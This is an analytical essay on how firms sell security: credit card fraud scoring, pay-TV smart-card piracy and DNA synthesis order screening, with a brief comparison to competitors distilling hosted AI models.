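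Horan (2014) recalls in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* that counterfeit credit cards were becoming a serious problem in the early 1990s. American law had limited a customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50 since 1970, and the banks that issued the cards bore most of the cost of counterfeits. Criminals had learned to copy the cards' physical security features, so the banks began looking for fraud in the payments themselves.

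### From a card's history to a score

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the details to the bank that issued the card, which must approve or decline the payment within seconds. In that time, a fraud-scoring system measures how far the payment departs from the card's profile, which records details such as the usual amounts, places and kinds of shop. Buying three televisions in an hour, for example, would stand out on a card normally used for groceries.

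A neural network combines these measurements into one score. This type of statistical model adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits past examples, in this case payments that the bank knows were genuine or fraudulent. The system also gives reasons for a high score so that an analyst knows what to check, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*.

The bank then chooses a threshold. If a payment scores above it, the bank declines the payment or contacts the customer. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers.

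### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is so rare that even an accurate system flags more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimated that 4.38 in every 10,000 American noncash payments were fraudulent in 2015. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, a million payments would include 400 frauds and 999,600 genuine payments.

At a low threshold, the system catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. At a higher threshold, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

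| Result for a million payments | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 320 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 80 | 200 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 9,996 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 3.1% | 16.7% |

At the low threshold, the system correctly clears 99% of genuine payments, but about 97% of its alerts are false. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance because a system that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate.

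The better threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. The lower threshold stops 120 more frauds but flags about 9,000 more honest customers, or 75 for each extra fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the average loss from a British card fraud at £158. At that average, the lower threshold is worth using only if flagging an honest customer costs the bank less than about £2.10 in staff time, lost sales and annoyance.

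Early users had similar results. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, from about 1993, reports that with a system from Nestor, Mellon Bank's investigators cut their follow-up calls to about 120 and found four frauds a day. If the calls are also a daily figure, one call in 30 uncovered a fraud, 28 times Mellon's previous rate. The wait between blocking an account and assigning an investigator fell from 11 days to two, which must have helped customers whose accounts were blocked by mistake.

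### Falcon and pooled data

Nestor's main rival was HNC, a San Diego company that had developed neural networks for the US Defense Department. HNC introduced its Falcon system in September 1992 (HNC, 1993). Colonial National Bank soon reported that Falcon had cut its losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the post by as much as 50%.

Machine Learning Times traces Falcon's success to a small group of banks that agreed to combine their data under HNC's direction. To see why this helped, suppose a criminal ring copies 500 cards, spread evenly over 50 banks. Each bank sees ten cases among millions of payments, too few to train a model on, but a specialist with data from all 50 banks sees 500. If every victim had recently bought petrol at the same station, the pooled data would also show where the ring was copying the cards, while a bank with ten victims might dismiss the shared station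 as coincidence.

A large bank could have built its own scoring system, but its competitors would have been unlikely to share their customers' records with it. HNC was not a bank, so it could collect data from all of them. Each new member improved the model for the others, and a newcomer with a more sophisticated model but no data would have struggled to match HNC's.

A bank could also evaluate a scoring system by running it on the previous year's payments, when it already knew which had been fraudulent, and counting the frauds caught and the customers blocked. The refund rules helped too, because customers who expect their money back report fraud, and their reports become training examples. British banks that turned away complaints about cash machines lost this information.

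By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001) reports that HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit card transactions. FICO, the company known for its credit scores, bought HNC in 2002. In *Fraud Prevention*, FICO says Falcon now protects more than four billion cards and over 10,000 institutions contribute data.

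The card networks were the obvious threat to this position, since they see the card spending of every bank's customers. HNC worked with Mastercard early on. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) describes a joint product that combined data on cardholders, merchants and places. Visa and Mastercard now sell their own fraud scoring, but each sees only the payments on its own network, while an independent firm can cover both.

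FICO's claim that card fraud losses have fallen dramatically worldwide since Falcon's launch can be true only as a share of spending. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud* put losses from card theft and counterfeiting at about $1.5 billion a year in 1997, and the Nilson Report, a trade publication, puts worldwide card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. The 1997 figure uses a narrower definition of fraud, but that and inflation cannot account for a gap that large.

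### The PCI standard and its assessors

Scoring helps a bank stop a thief from using a stolen card number, but it does not prevent the original theft, which often happens at a shop or a payment processor. In the early 2000s, the banks that had issued the cards bore much of the resulting loss, so it was an external cost for the shop whose computers had been breached.

The card companies dealt with this by contract. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on a common set of security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a council to run it. The rules require anyone who handles card data to encrypt it, restrict who can see it, test their systems regularly and never keep the card's security code after a payment goes through. A merchant that breaks the rules risks penalties, which the card companies impose through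 the merchant's bank.

The standard created a market for assessors. The largest merchants, roughly those with more than six million payments a year on one network, must pass a yearly assessment, usually by a firm the council has approved. Most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Without the requirement, few merchants would have paid for an outside assessment to protect other companies' money.

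The merchant chooses and pays the assessor, a weakness Anderson also found in Common Criteria. Some companies that passed had serious breaches soon afterwards. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in 2008, and in January 2009 it disclosed a break-in that prosecutors later said had exposed about 130 million card numbers. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from its shop terminals.

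Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found to be complying with the standard at the time of the breach. This claim is hard to disprove, because an investigator who knows that thieves got in will nearly always find a broken rule. If true, it means that a certificate is weak evidence of a company's security a few months later. Neither breach shows that the standard was useless, because companies that followed it and kept thieves out would not have made the news.

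### The American liability shift of 2015

A magnetic stripe gives the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A card's chip produces a different code each time, which makes a copy nearly useless at a chip terminal. Governments in some countries pushed banks and shops to adopt chips in the 2000s. Card networks later did the same in the United States by changing who paid for fraud.

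Until October 2015, the issuing bank normally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. After that date, the shop bore the loss if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. The bank still paid if both sides or neither had adopted chips. When the shop is liable, the bank takes back the money for the sale through a chargeback (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*).

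The rule led many merchants to buy new terminals. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. It reported that counterfeit fraud fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% at all merchants. The 62% figure better measures the overall effect because some criminals took their copied cards to shops that had not upgraded.

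Later data on debit cards are less encouraging. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional Federal Reserve bank, calculated counterfeit losses up to 2021, and the bank added figures for 2023 in a 2026 update. The table gives the loss in cents for every $100 spent in person.

| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
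| Star, NYCE, Pulse and similar | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in early 2019, so both sets of numbers may be right. Hayashi also had to estimate how much spending was in person. Even so, the rebound by 2021 suggests the early gains on the larger networks did not last.

Hayashi's tentative explanation is that more criminals were copying cards with devices hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps. They put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. Fuel pumps were an easy target because the new rule did not apply to petrol stations until October 2020. In France and Australia, where chips were already standard, counterfeit fraud was only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021.

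### Fraud moves to weaker channels

The chip doesn't protect online purchases, because online shops never read it. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud in the United States fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud per $100 of spending hardly changed.

People were also buying more online, which alone would have increased total remote fraud. But fraud per $100 of remote spending rose too, from 15.45 to 18.71 cents (Federal Reserve, 2018). Growth in online shopping cannot by itself explain the higher rate, so at least some criminals had probably switched to remote fraud.

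Britain went through the same change a decade earlier, after it introduced chip cards with PINs. *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that total card fraud there was 55% higher in 2017 than in 2010, driven by remote purchases and by lost or stolen cards. By 2025, according to UK Finance, counterfeit cards accounted for £4.7 million of losses and remote purchases for £423.5 million.

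Online merchants usually bear the loss from such fraud, so another group of specialists sells to them. Firms such as Signifyd and Riskified score a shop's orders and offer to repay the shop if an order they approved turns out to be fraudulent. The guarantee is credible because the losses are small and frequent, so the firm can predict its costs. It also removes most of the shop's difficulty in judging how well the firm detects fraud.

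Banks then added one-time passcodes to online payments, and criminals responded by tricking people into reading the codes out. The codes still seem to have helped. UK Finance credits them with reducing the average loss, which for remote purchases fell from £300 in 2015 to £132 in 2025. However, the number of cases more than doubled over roughly the same period. Banks refund nearly all of the victims, but each still has to report the fraud and replace a card.

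Some fraud has moved from cards to bank transfers. British losses from scams in which the victim makes the transfer rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, almost as much as losses from card fraud. Scoring systems have trouble stopping these payments because the real customer makes them and may ignore a warning. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* notes that the increase came despite new rules that make banks reimburse victims. One year is too short to judge those rules, since victims of investment and romance scams often take years to realise what has happened, and many of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began earlier.

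### Loss rates by 2026

Total losses can rise just because people spend more on cards, so the loss for every 100 pounds or dollars spent is a better measure. The worldwide figure below comes from the Nilson Report, as reported in Mammoth Times' *Global card fraud losses at 33 billion* (2026). The Australian figure comes from AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, and the American one from ICBA's *Fed report* (2025), a bankers' association's summary of Federal Reserve data.

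| Cards | Latest period | Loss per 100 spent | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2024 | 6.43 cents | 6.58 cents (2023) |
| Britain | 2025 | 5.7 pence | 8.4 pence (2016) |
| Australia | Year to June 2025 | 7.2 cents | 7.8 cents (a year earlier) |
| United States, debit cards from large banks | 2023 | 17.6 cents | 7.8 cents (2011) |

The organisations count fraud somewhat differently, but the trends within each country are informative. Britain's rate fell by about a third in nine years, so defences there reduced card fraud overall rather than just moving it from one kind of card payment to another, although the scams on bank transfers offset part of the gain. The American debit rate more than doubled in 12 years. On Nilson's figures for all types of card, the United States had 26% of the world's card spending in 2024 and 42% of the losses, so its loss rate was about twice that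 of the rest of the world.

American law still protects customers who report fraud promptly, so a refund rule is evidently not enough to keep fraud low. Security measures matter too. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015, fraud losses per $100 were more than three times as high for in-person payments and withdrawals without a PIN as for those with one. The United States adopted chips for credit cards without requiring a PIN, and in 2018 the card networks dropped the signature requirement as well. Skipping these checks makes paying quicker, which benefits the networks and banks that earn fees on each sale.

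Merchants bear much of the resulting fraud losses, and even if they install a terminal, they cannot make a bank require a PIN. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a lobby group's summary of Federal Reserve data, reports that merchants bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9% two years earlier. The banks' share fell from 33.4% to 28.3%, which left more than a fifth for cardholders. Hayashi found that cardholders' losses had been rising even though the rules protecting them had not changed, and suggests that customers may be reporting fraud later or that banks may have become stricter about refunds.

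## Pay-television piracy and the smart-card suppliers

A satellite broadcaster sends the same signal to every dish in its area, whether or not the owner pays, so its protection has to work inside equipment that the viewer can take apart. Pay-television companies used chips similar to those on bank cards, but viewers could save money by breaking them, whereas bank customers want the money their chips protect to stay safe. AI developers face a related problem with distillation, because a competitor can train on the answers they have to give customers.

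### Conditional access and replaceable cards

Conditional access is a system that lets only paying customers watch a broadcast that anyone in the area can receive. A typical digital version works like this:

1. The broadcaster scrambles the picture with a key, called a control word, that changes every few seconds.
2. It encrypts each control word and broadcasts it alongside the picture.
3. It also broadcasts messages to subscribers' smart cards (plastic cards that each contain a small computer), listing the channels each subscriber has paid for.
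4. When the viewer picks a channel, the receiver passes the encrypted control word to the card. If the card has permission for that channel, it decrypts the control word, and the receiver uses it to unscramble the picture.

The most important secrets are on the card. If pirates extract them, the broadcaster can post new cards to its customers and stop supporting the old ones, which is much cheaper than replacing every receiver. Engineers call this renewable security.

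Replacing the cards is still a large job. In 2002 the American satellite broadcaster DirecTV began sending out its fourth generation of cards in eight years. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to distribute more than 15 million cards, at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printed instructions and customer support.

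### The specialist suppliers

Most broadcasters bought conditional access from specialists. NDS, which began as an Israeli start-up in 1988, supplied Sky in Britain and later DirecTV. Nagravision belonged to the Swiss Kudelski Group, and Irdeto was Dutch.

The smart-card suppliers had few customers, as a company protecting model weights would, but each broadcaster needed a card for every receiver and had to replace all its cards from time to time. By the end of 2004, NDS had more than 50 million active cards and quarterly revenue of $142 million, according to the trade news site informitv. Broadcasters had a strong reason to pay for security because piracy threatened their subscription income. They could also learn that pirates had broken a card's security by looking at what the pirates were selling.

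Sharing a supplier had drawbacks. DirecTV's first cards were based on a Sky card that pirates had broken in Europe by 1995, and pirates quickly broke the American version too.

In late 2001 DirecTV told NDS that it would design its own cards, and it began the change the following April. DirecTV's executive vice president, Dave Baylor, told Next TV that some things were too important to leave to a supplier, and that the company could start on a new design sooner if it didn't have to negotiate a fee first. By late 2004 DirecTV was again one of NDS's main customers. But in the meantime News Corporation, which controlled NDS, had bought a controlling stake in DirecTV's parent company, so the return to NDS doesn't show that the in-house work had failed.

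### The trade in altered cards

Pirates reprogrammed genuine cards to unlock every channel. The trade flourished in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling altered cards was not a crime in early 2001. Selling them was a crime in the United States, where the Department of Justice announced four guilty pleas and charges against six more people after an undercover operation called Smartcard.net.

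DirecTV could not detect an altered card remotely, because its receivers could report back only by telephone, and only about billing. Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* reports an estimate by Bob Scherman, the editor of a trade magazine, that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite service worth $50 a month each. That comes to $300 million a year, but Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* points out that many of these viewers would never have paid for the service.

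DirecTV occasionally broadcast a signal that disabled altered cards. An altered card cost $150 to $300, and although dealers could usually repair a disabled one, the repair could cost as much again. A viewer who paid $300 for a card and $300 for one repair within a year had spent $600, as much as a subscriber paying $50 a month. If the card and each repair cost $150, three repairs in a year brought the total to the same amount. The signals could therefore discourage piracy even though none of them stopped it permanently.

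### DirecTV's strike of January 2001

DirecTV spent more than a year preparing the best-known of these signals. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes it based on accounts from pirates, because DirecTV would not discuss the details.

In the 1990s, DirecTV broadcast a program to the smart cards in its receivers. The program searched for altered code and damaged any card that contained it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then began sending a few bytes of data at a time to all "H" generation cards, and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked the new bytes. To keep watching, pirates had to copy the bytes onto their cards by hand or make the cards writable again.

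By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 of these updates, and pirates had realised that the bytes were pieces of a program. Many had in effect installed the program themselves. DirecTV activated it on January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to an analysis on a hackers' website, the program put an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody could rewrite.

Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reports that engineers from NDS worked on the strike and that a DirecTV spokesman called it "by far our most successful effort". Neither company published a figure, and outside estimates vary widely. Sound & Vision gave an estimate without naming a source and dated the strike six days late. Another estimate comes from an unattributed account in Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*.

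| Estimate of the damage | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Thousands of cards | Pirates, in The Register |
| 75% to 80% of altered cards | A pirate website, in Next TV |
| 100,000 cards, or 98% of pirates' access | Unattributed, on Slashdot |
| More than 200,000 viewers, mostly in Canada | No source named, in Sound & Vision |
| Hundreds of thousands of cards | No source named, in Keough |

If 100,000 cards were 98% of the total, only about 102,000 altered cards existed, which would make the last two estimates impossible. Scherman's figure of 500,000 pirates cannot show which estimate is right, because it includes other satellite services and card types. The sources agree only that the strike disabled most altered H cards. Even DirecTV could not have counted the disabled cards directly, because a disabled receiver sent no report.

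Dealers soon advertised repairs. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes one that used a personal computer to stand in for the card's damaged parts. The operator of a pirate website expected this method to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting for H cards. A DirecTV spokesman called the strike a short-term solution.

Replacing the cards reduced piracy for longer. DirecTV reduced piracy substantially only after further card swaps, even though someone leaked secrets of its newest card. In January 2003 the FBI arrested a man accused of stealing those secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Arrested for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2003). The documents containing them had left DirecTV's control because of its lawsuit with NDS over the card's design.

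### EchoStar's lawsuit against NDS

A firm that designs smart cards needs to know how pirates break them, and it can learn a lot by breaking its competitors' cards. It may also profit if those cards fail. SatNews' *NDS On Guard Duty For Premiere* (2008) reports that Premiere, the largest pay-television operator in Germany and Austria, had to replace its existing cards when it switched to NDS in 2008.

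EchoStar, DirecTV's main American rival, accused NDS of acting on this incentive. EchoStar's Dish Network service used Nagravision's technology through a joint venture called NagraStar. In 2003 EchoStar and NagraStar sued NDS, alleging that NDS engineers in Israel had extracted the code from Dish Network's cards. They also alleged that in December 2000 Christopher Tarnovsky, a hacker working for NDS, had posted online instructions for breaking the cards. EchoStar said the resulting piracy had forced it to spend more than $94 million on new cards. It asked for about $2 billion in damages, penalties and lost profits.

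NDS admitted taking the cards apart but denied leaking anything. Tarnovsky testified that NDS hired him to develop pirating software and sent his first $20,000 in cash hidden inside electronic devices, according to the ABA Journal's *Testimony*. He denied using the software against Dish. NDS's lawyers argued that weaknesses in EchoStar's system had been on the internet for years. Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty* quotes one of them saying that EchoStar "just wants someone to pay for their card swap".

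In May 2008 the jury rejected the central accusation. It found NDS liable only for what the parties called the P1 Test, in which Tarnovsky tested a piracy method by receiving EchoStar's signal once without permission. The jury put the actual damage at $45.69, the price of one smart card according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*, and awarded $1,500 in statutory damages.

EchoStar and NDS both claimed victory, but the appeals court treated NDS as the clear winner. The Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) called the P1 Test incidental to a case about the mass breach of EchoStar's security, and ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million of NDS's legal fees. After the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, NDS received $18.9 million, according to SatNews' *NDS + EchoStar… Damages Now Received From EchoStar* (2012).

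The verdict means EchoStar failed to prove that NDS caused the piracy, but it does not clear the industry. In *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al*, trial judge David Carter barred NDS from intercepting EchoStar's signal again, because both sides admitted to this kind of testing and indicated that it was "pervasive in the satellite security industry". He also wrote that both broadcasters, through their security suppliers, appeared to have acted unlawfully to some degree. Next TV's *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up* reports that he was troubled to find known pirates working as paid consultants for both sides.

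In 2012 the BBC made a similar accusation in Britain, alleging that NDS had leaked the codes for cards used by ONdigital, a competitor of Sky, and so contributed to the 2002 collapse of ONdigital's successor, ITV Digital (Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012)). News Corporation was also Sky's largest shareholder, so it stood to gain twice from such a leak. NDS denied the claim and said it had used the pirate website involved to catch hackers. ITV Digital had also agreed to pay £315 million for the rights to football matches that attracted few viewers, which could have ruined it without any piracy.

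Neither accusation proves sabotage, but both show that customers who buy protection from such a firm cannot easily tell whether it is studying competitors' weaknesses for defence or helping others exploit them.

### From altered cards to illegal streams

As home internet connections improved, pirates found a way to profit from cards they had not broken. In card sharing, a subscriber puts a valid card in a computer, where it decrypts control words as designed, and the computer sends them over the internet to other people's receivers. Since the control word for a channel is the same for every viewer, one card can serve many households.

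Legal television was moving to the internet too. A streaming service can identify the account requesting each programme and withhold it, which a satellite broadcaster cannot do. Ross Anderson's chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) calls managing subscriptions to such services "fairly straightforward". Services still encrypt the video and send each customer's device a separate licence containing the key, but Google, Apple and Microsoft now build much of this technology into their browsers and devices. The specialist suppliers' market became less valuable. Cisco bought NDS for about $5 billion in 2012 and sold its video software business, including the former NDS, for a reported $1 billion in 2018.

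Piracy has continued with streaming because the customer's screen still has to show the picture. Today's pirates typically capture the video from a legitimate subscription and stream it to their own customers. In November 2024 Italian police said they had broken up a network with more than 22 million users and revenue of €250 million a month, or about €11 per user. The police estimates may be too high, but they describe a business much larger than the trade in altered cards. Broadcasters and their suppliers now hide a different mark in each customer's video so they can trace an illegal stream to an account and close that account.

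### How far the comparison with distillation goes

Distillers resemble today's pirates more than the pirates of 2001. They collect the model's answers through accounts that appear legitimate, often with help from resellers, rather than breaking into the model. Better protection for the weights does not stop them, just as a secure card did not stop card sharing.

Unlike satellite broadcasters, AI developers see every request and can close an account, change an answer or withhold the model's reasoning. Anderson suggested in 2008 that running software on the seller's computers might be the ultimate copy protection, because the customer never receives a copy. Customers of a hosted AI model don't receive its weights, but a competitor can use its answers to reproduce some of its capabilities.

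Most pirate viewers want to watch a programme once, and when a broadcaster cuts them off, they lose the current programme and all later ones. A distiller who loses access keeps the answers already collected and any model trained on them, and the developer cannot disable these as a broadcaster disables pirate cards by issuing new ones. The distiller can also use that model to compete with the developer, whereas a household with an altered card does not compete with the broadcaster.

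Partial success is therefore worth less to an AI developer than to a broadcaster. A broadcaster that cuts off 98% of its pirates removes roughly 98% of the problem. If Anthropic had blocked 98% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, about three million would have remained, 600 times as many as the Shanghai researchers needed to improve a Qwen model, although copying a wide range of abilities would take more answers than the Shanghai project used.

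Cutting off a distiller still has some value, because a copied model falls behind as the original improves. A distiller who wants to keep up has to return for each new release, as MiniMax did during its campaign.

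## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Broadcasters bought smart cards to protect their own income, but a company that makes DNA to order would lose comparatively little if a customer used its product to build a dangerous virus. Checking customers' identities also doesn't benefit the honest ones. Several of the largest suppliers still agreed in 2009 to check every order, though no government required it.

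### What a synthesis company does

DNA stores genetic instructions as a sequence of four chemical units called bases. A researcher who needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule chemically and posts it. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. Some laboratories buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site.

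In 2002, American scientists reported making live poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially supplied DNA. Four years later, a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome. The journalist had taken scientists' advice on how to keep the hazard low, but the story showed that many suppliers did not check their orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

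Suppliers screen both the customer and the order. They verify the customer's identity and connection to an organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA. They also use software to compare the order with sequences of concern, which are genetic sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer about the purpose, the safety measures and any export licence before the supplier fills or refuses it. Kane and Parker (2024) describe this process in *Screening State of Play*, based on the answers of 18 organisations, mostly suppliers, that they questioned in late 2023. A match is often innocent, because researchers who study a pathogen need its genes.

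### Who loses when screening fails

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the world market for DNA synthesis at $5.95 billion in 2026. A severe pandemic can cost trillions. The whole industry could not compensate the victims, and a single supplier would go bankrupt after paying a tiny part of the damage, so nearly all of the possible loss is an external cost.

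Suppliers have some reasons of their own to be careful. American law restricts who may receive certain sequences, and a disaster would ruin the reputation of the company that sold the DNA. It would also make customers and regulators wary of that company's competitors, so each supplier has an interest in making the others screen.

Customers have no such interest. A bank's fraud checks protect the cardholder's money, but a laboratory gets the same DNA from a careful supplier as it would elsewhere, possibly later and after more questions, so it has no reason to pay extra. Even so, seven of the organisations that Kane and Parker interviewed pass on to customers at least part of the cost of screening or of handling import and export rules.

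### What checking costs

At the start of the century, gene-length DNA cost several dollars a base. By the early 2020s some suppliers were charging less than ten cents. The cost of reviewing a suspicious order has not fallen nearly as fast, because a skilled person has to do it. Epstein and colleagues report that when the American government consulted the industry in 2020, respondents said screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA.

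Published accounts give few figures for the cost of a review, so the table uses invented ones. It assumes an order of 1,000 bases, a review that costs $40 in staff time, and software that flags 2% of orders.

| | At $1 a base | At 8 cents a base |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the order | $1,000 | $80 |
| Cost of a review, as a share of the price | 4% | 50% |
| Average cost of reviews across all orders | 0.08% of sales | 1% of sales |

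One per cent of sales is a fifth of the profit of a supplier with a 5% margin. The 1% excludes software, customer checks, and orders lost to faster rivals.

Three of the suppliers that Kane and Parker interviewed did not find screening too costly. The other established members of the industry's consortium noticed the cost, and a few said time was the largest part of it. Many thought the cost reasonable given the consequences of producing something dangerous. These answers probably understate the objections, because 15 of the 18 respondents were the consortium or its members, and 38 other organisations the researchers approached did not take part.

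A supplier that does little or no screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, since the supplier benefits from the industry's good reputation while others pay to maintain it. The supplier may also attract customers whose orders other suppliers would question.

### Competitors agree on a standard

A 2004 American law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. It defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. In 2006, seven companies formed a consortium to coordinate their security practices and lobby for better rules. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

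By 2009 the industry had two competing proposals. A group founded by German companies was finishing a code under which human experts would examine possible matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest suppliers, wanted software to compare orders with a prepared list, without human review of the results. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did, and its supporters withdrew the proposal within months.

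On November 19, 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to screen every order and customer, have an expert review possible matches, and keep records for eight years. These commitments were much closer to the German group's code than to the cheaper proposal.

The stricter version of the standard prevailed, although competition might have been expected to weaken it. The companies were few and well known, so each could see what the others were doing, and the American government was about to publish its own guidance. Hundreds of small suppliers in many countries would find it much harder to hold one another to an agreement.

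The government's final guidance, issued in October 2010, was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers usually sell whole genes. Some people in the industry considered it less strict than their existing practice. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research organisation, found widespread compliance. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported doubts about whether screening would remain feasible and effective.

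The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced this advice in October 2023 with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. The new version extended screening to RNA, shorter sequences, and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. It also advised resellers, laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines, but it was still voluntary.

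### How much of the market screens

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The IGSC has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both figures can be right, because the largest companies are the most likely to screen, and some others may screen without announcing it.

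The number of suppliers matters more here than it would for card fraud. A bank that stops 80% of fraudulent payments avoids much of its losses. Someone who wants dangerous DNA can keep trying until a supplier accepts the order, so screening by companies with 80% of the capacity may stop far fewer than 80% of determined buyers. Screening still stops careless buyers, and each refusal gives the authorities a chance to investigate if the supplier reports it. However, Kane and Parker found that very few suppliers had defined procedures for reporting to the police.

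In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to prevent outsiders from working out which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. Publishing comparative tests like those that exposed poor antivirus products is therefore risky, because malicious customers could use the results to choose a supplier.

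Researchers who tested the system reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sold them DNA that they believed the suppliers should have refused. The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that its members had screened correctly and that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the IGSC is right about what the suppliers knew, the test is weak evidence of how they treat unknown customers.

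A 2025 test found that AI could help design sequences that some screening tools missed. After an update, the tools missed 3% of the harmful orders when tested again. The researchers came from Microsoft, two competing DNA suppliers, screening vendors and a non-profit group, so voluntary cooperation was still producing useful work.

### Why some groups give the tools away

Nine of the 13 established suppliers in Kane and Parker's interviews ran their own screening systems, often using BLAST, a free public program for comparing sequences. Three paid an outside company, and so did two newer suppliers. The usual vendors were Aclid, a specialist firm, and Battelle, a large research organisation. Suppliers disagreed about which arrangement was cheaper.

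Two non-profit projects offer free screening tools. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. Customers can therefore keep their designs secret, and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, offers open-source software called the Common Mechanism. IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that suppliers elsewhere do not see it as serving one powerful country.

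Offering screening for free makes sense because the DNA suppliers whose screening would reduce the risk most are often the least willing to pay for it. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the companies they bought from did little or no screening, largely because few of the countries had clear rules. A commercial vendor would struggle to sell screening to a company that has no legal duty to screen and no customers asking for it.

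A free screening program removes only part of the cost, since someone still has to review the matches. SecureDNA tries to reduce that work by automating the process and limiting false alarms. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper on the Common Mechanism, concluded that suppliers would need further incentives, particularly outside the United States.

### From advice to a condition of funding

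President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for using federal research funding to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Under the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, and revised it that September. Starting on April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

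President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the framework's starting date, he signed another order calling for a stronger framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues say this order rescinded the existing framework, but a notice on the health department's website, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies would "revise or replace" it. Researchers were unsure which rules applied.

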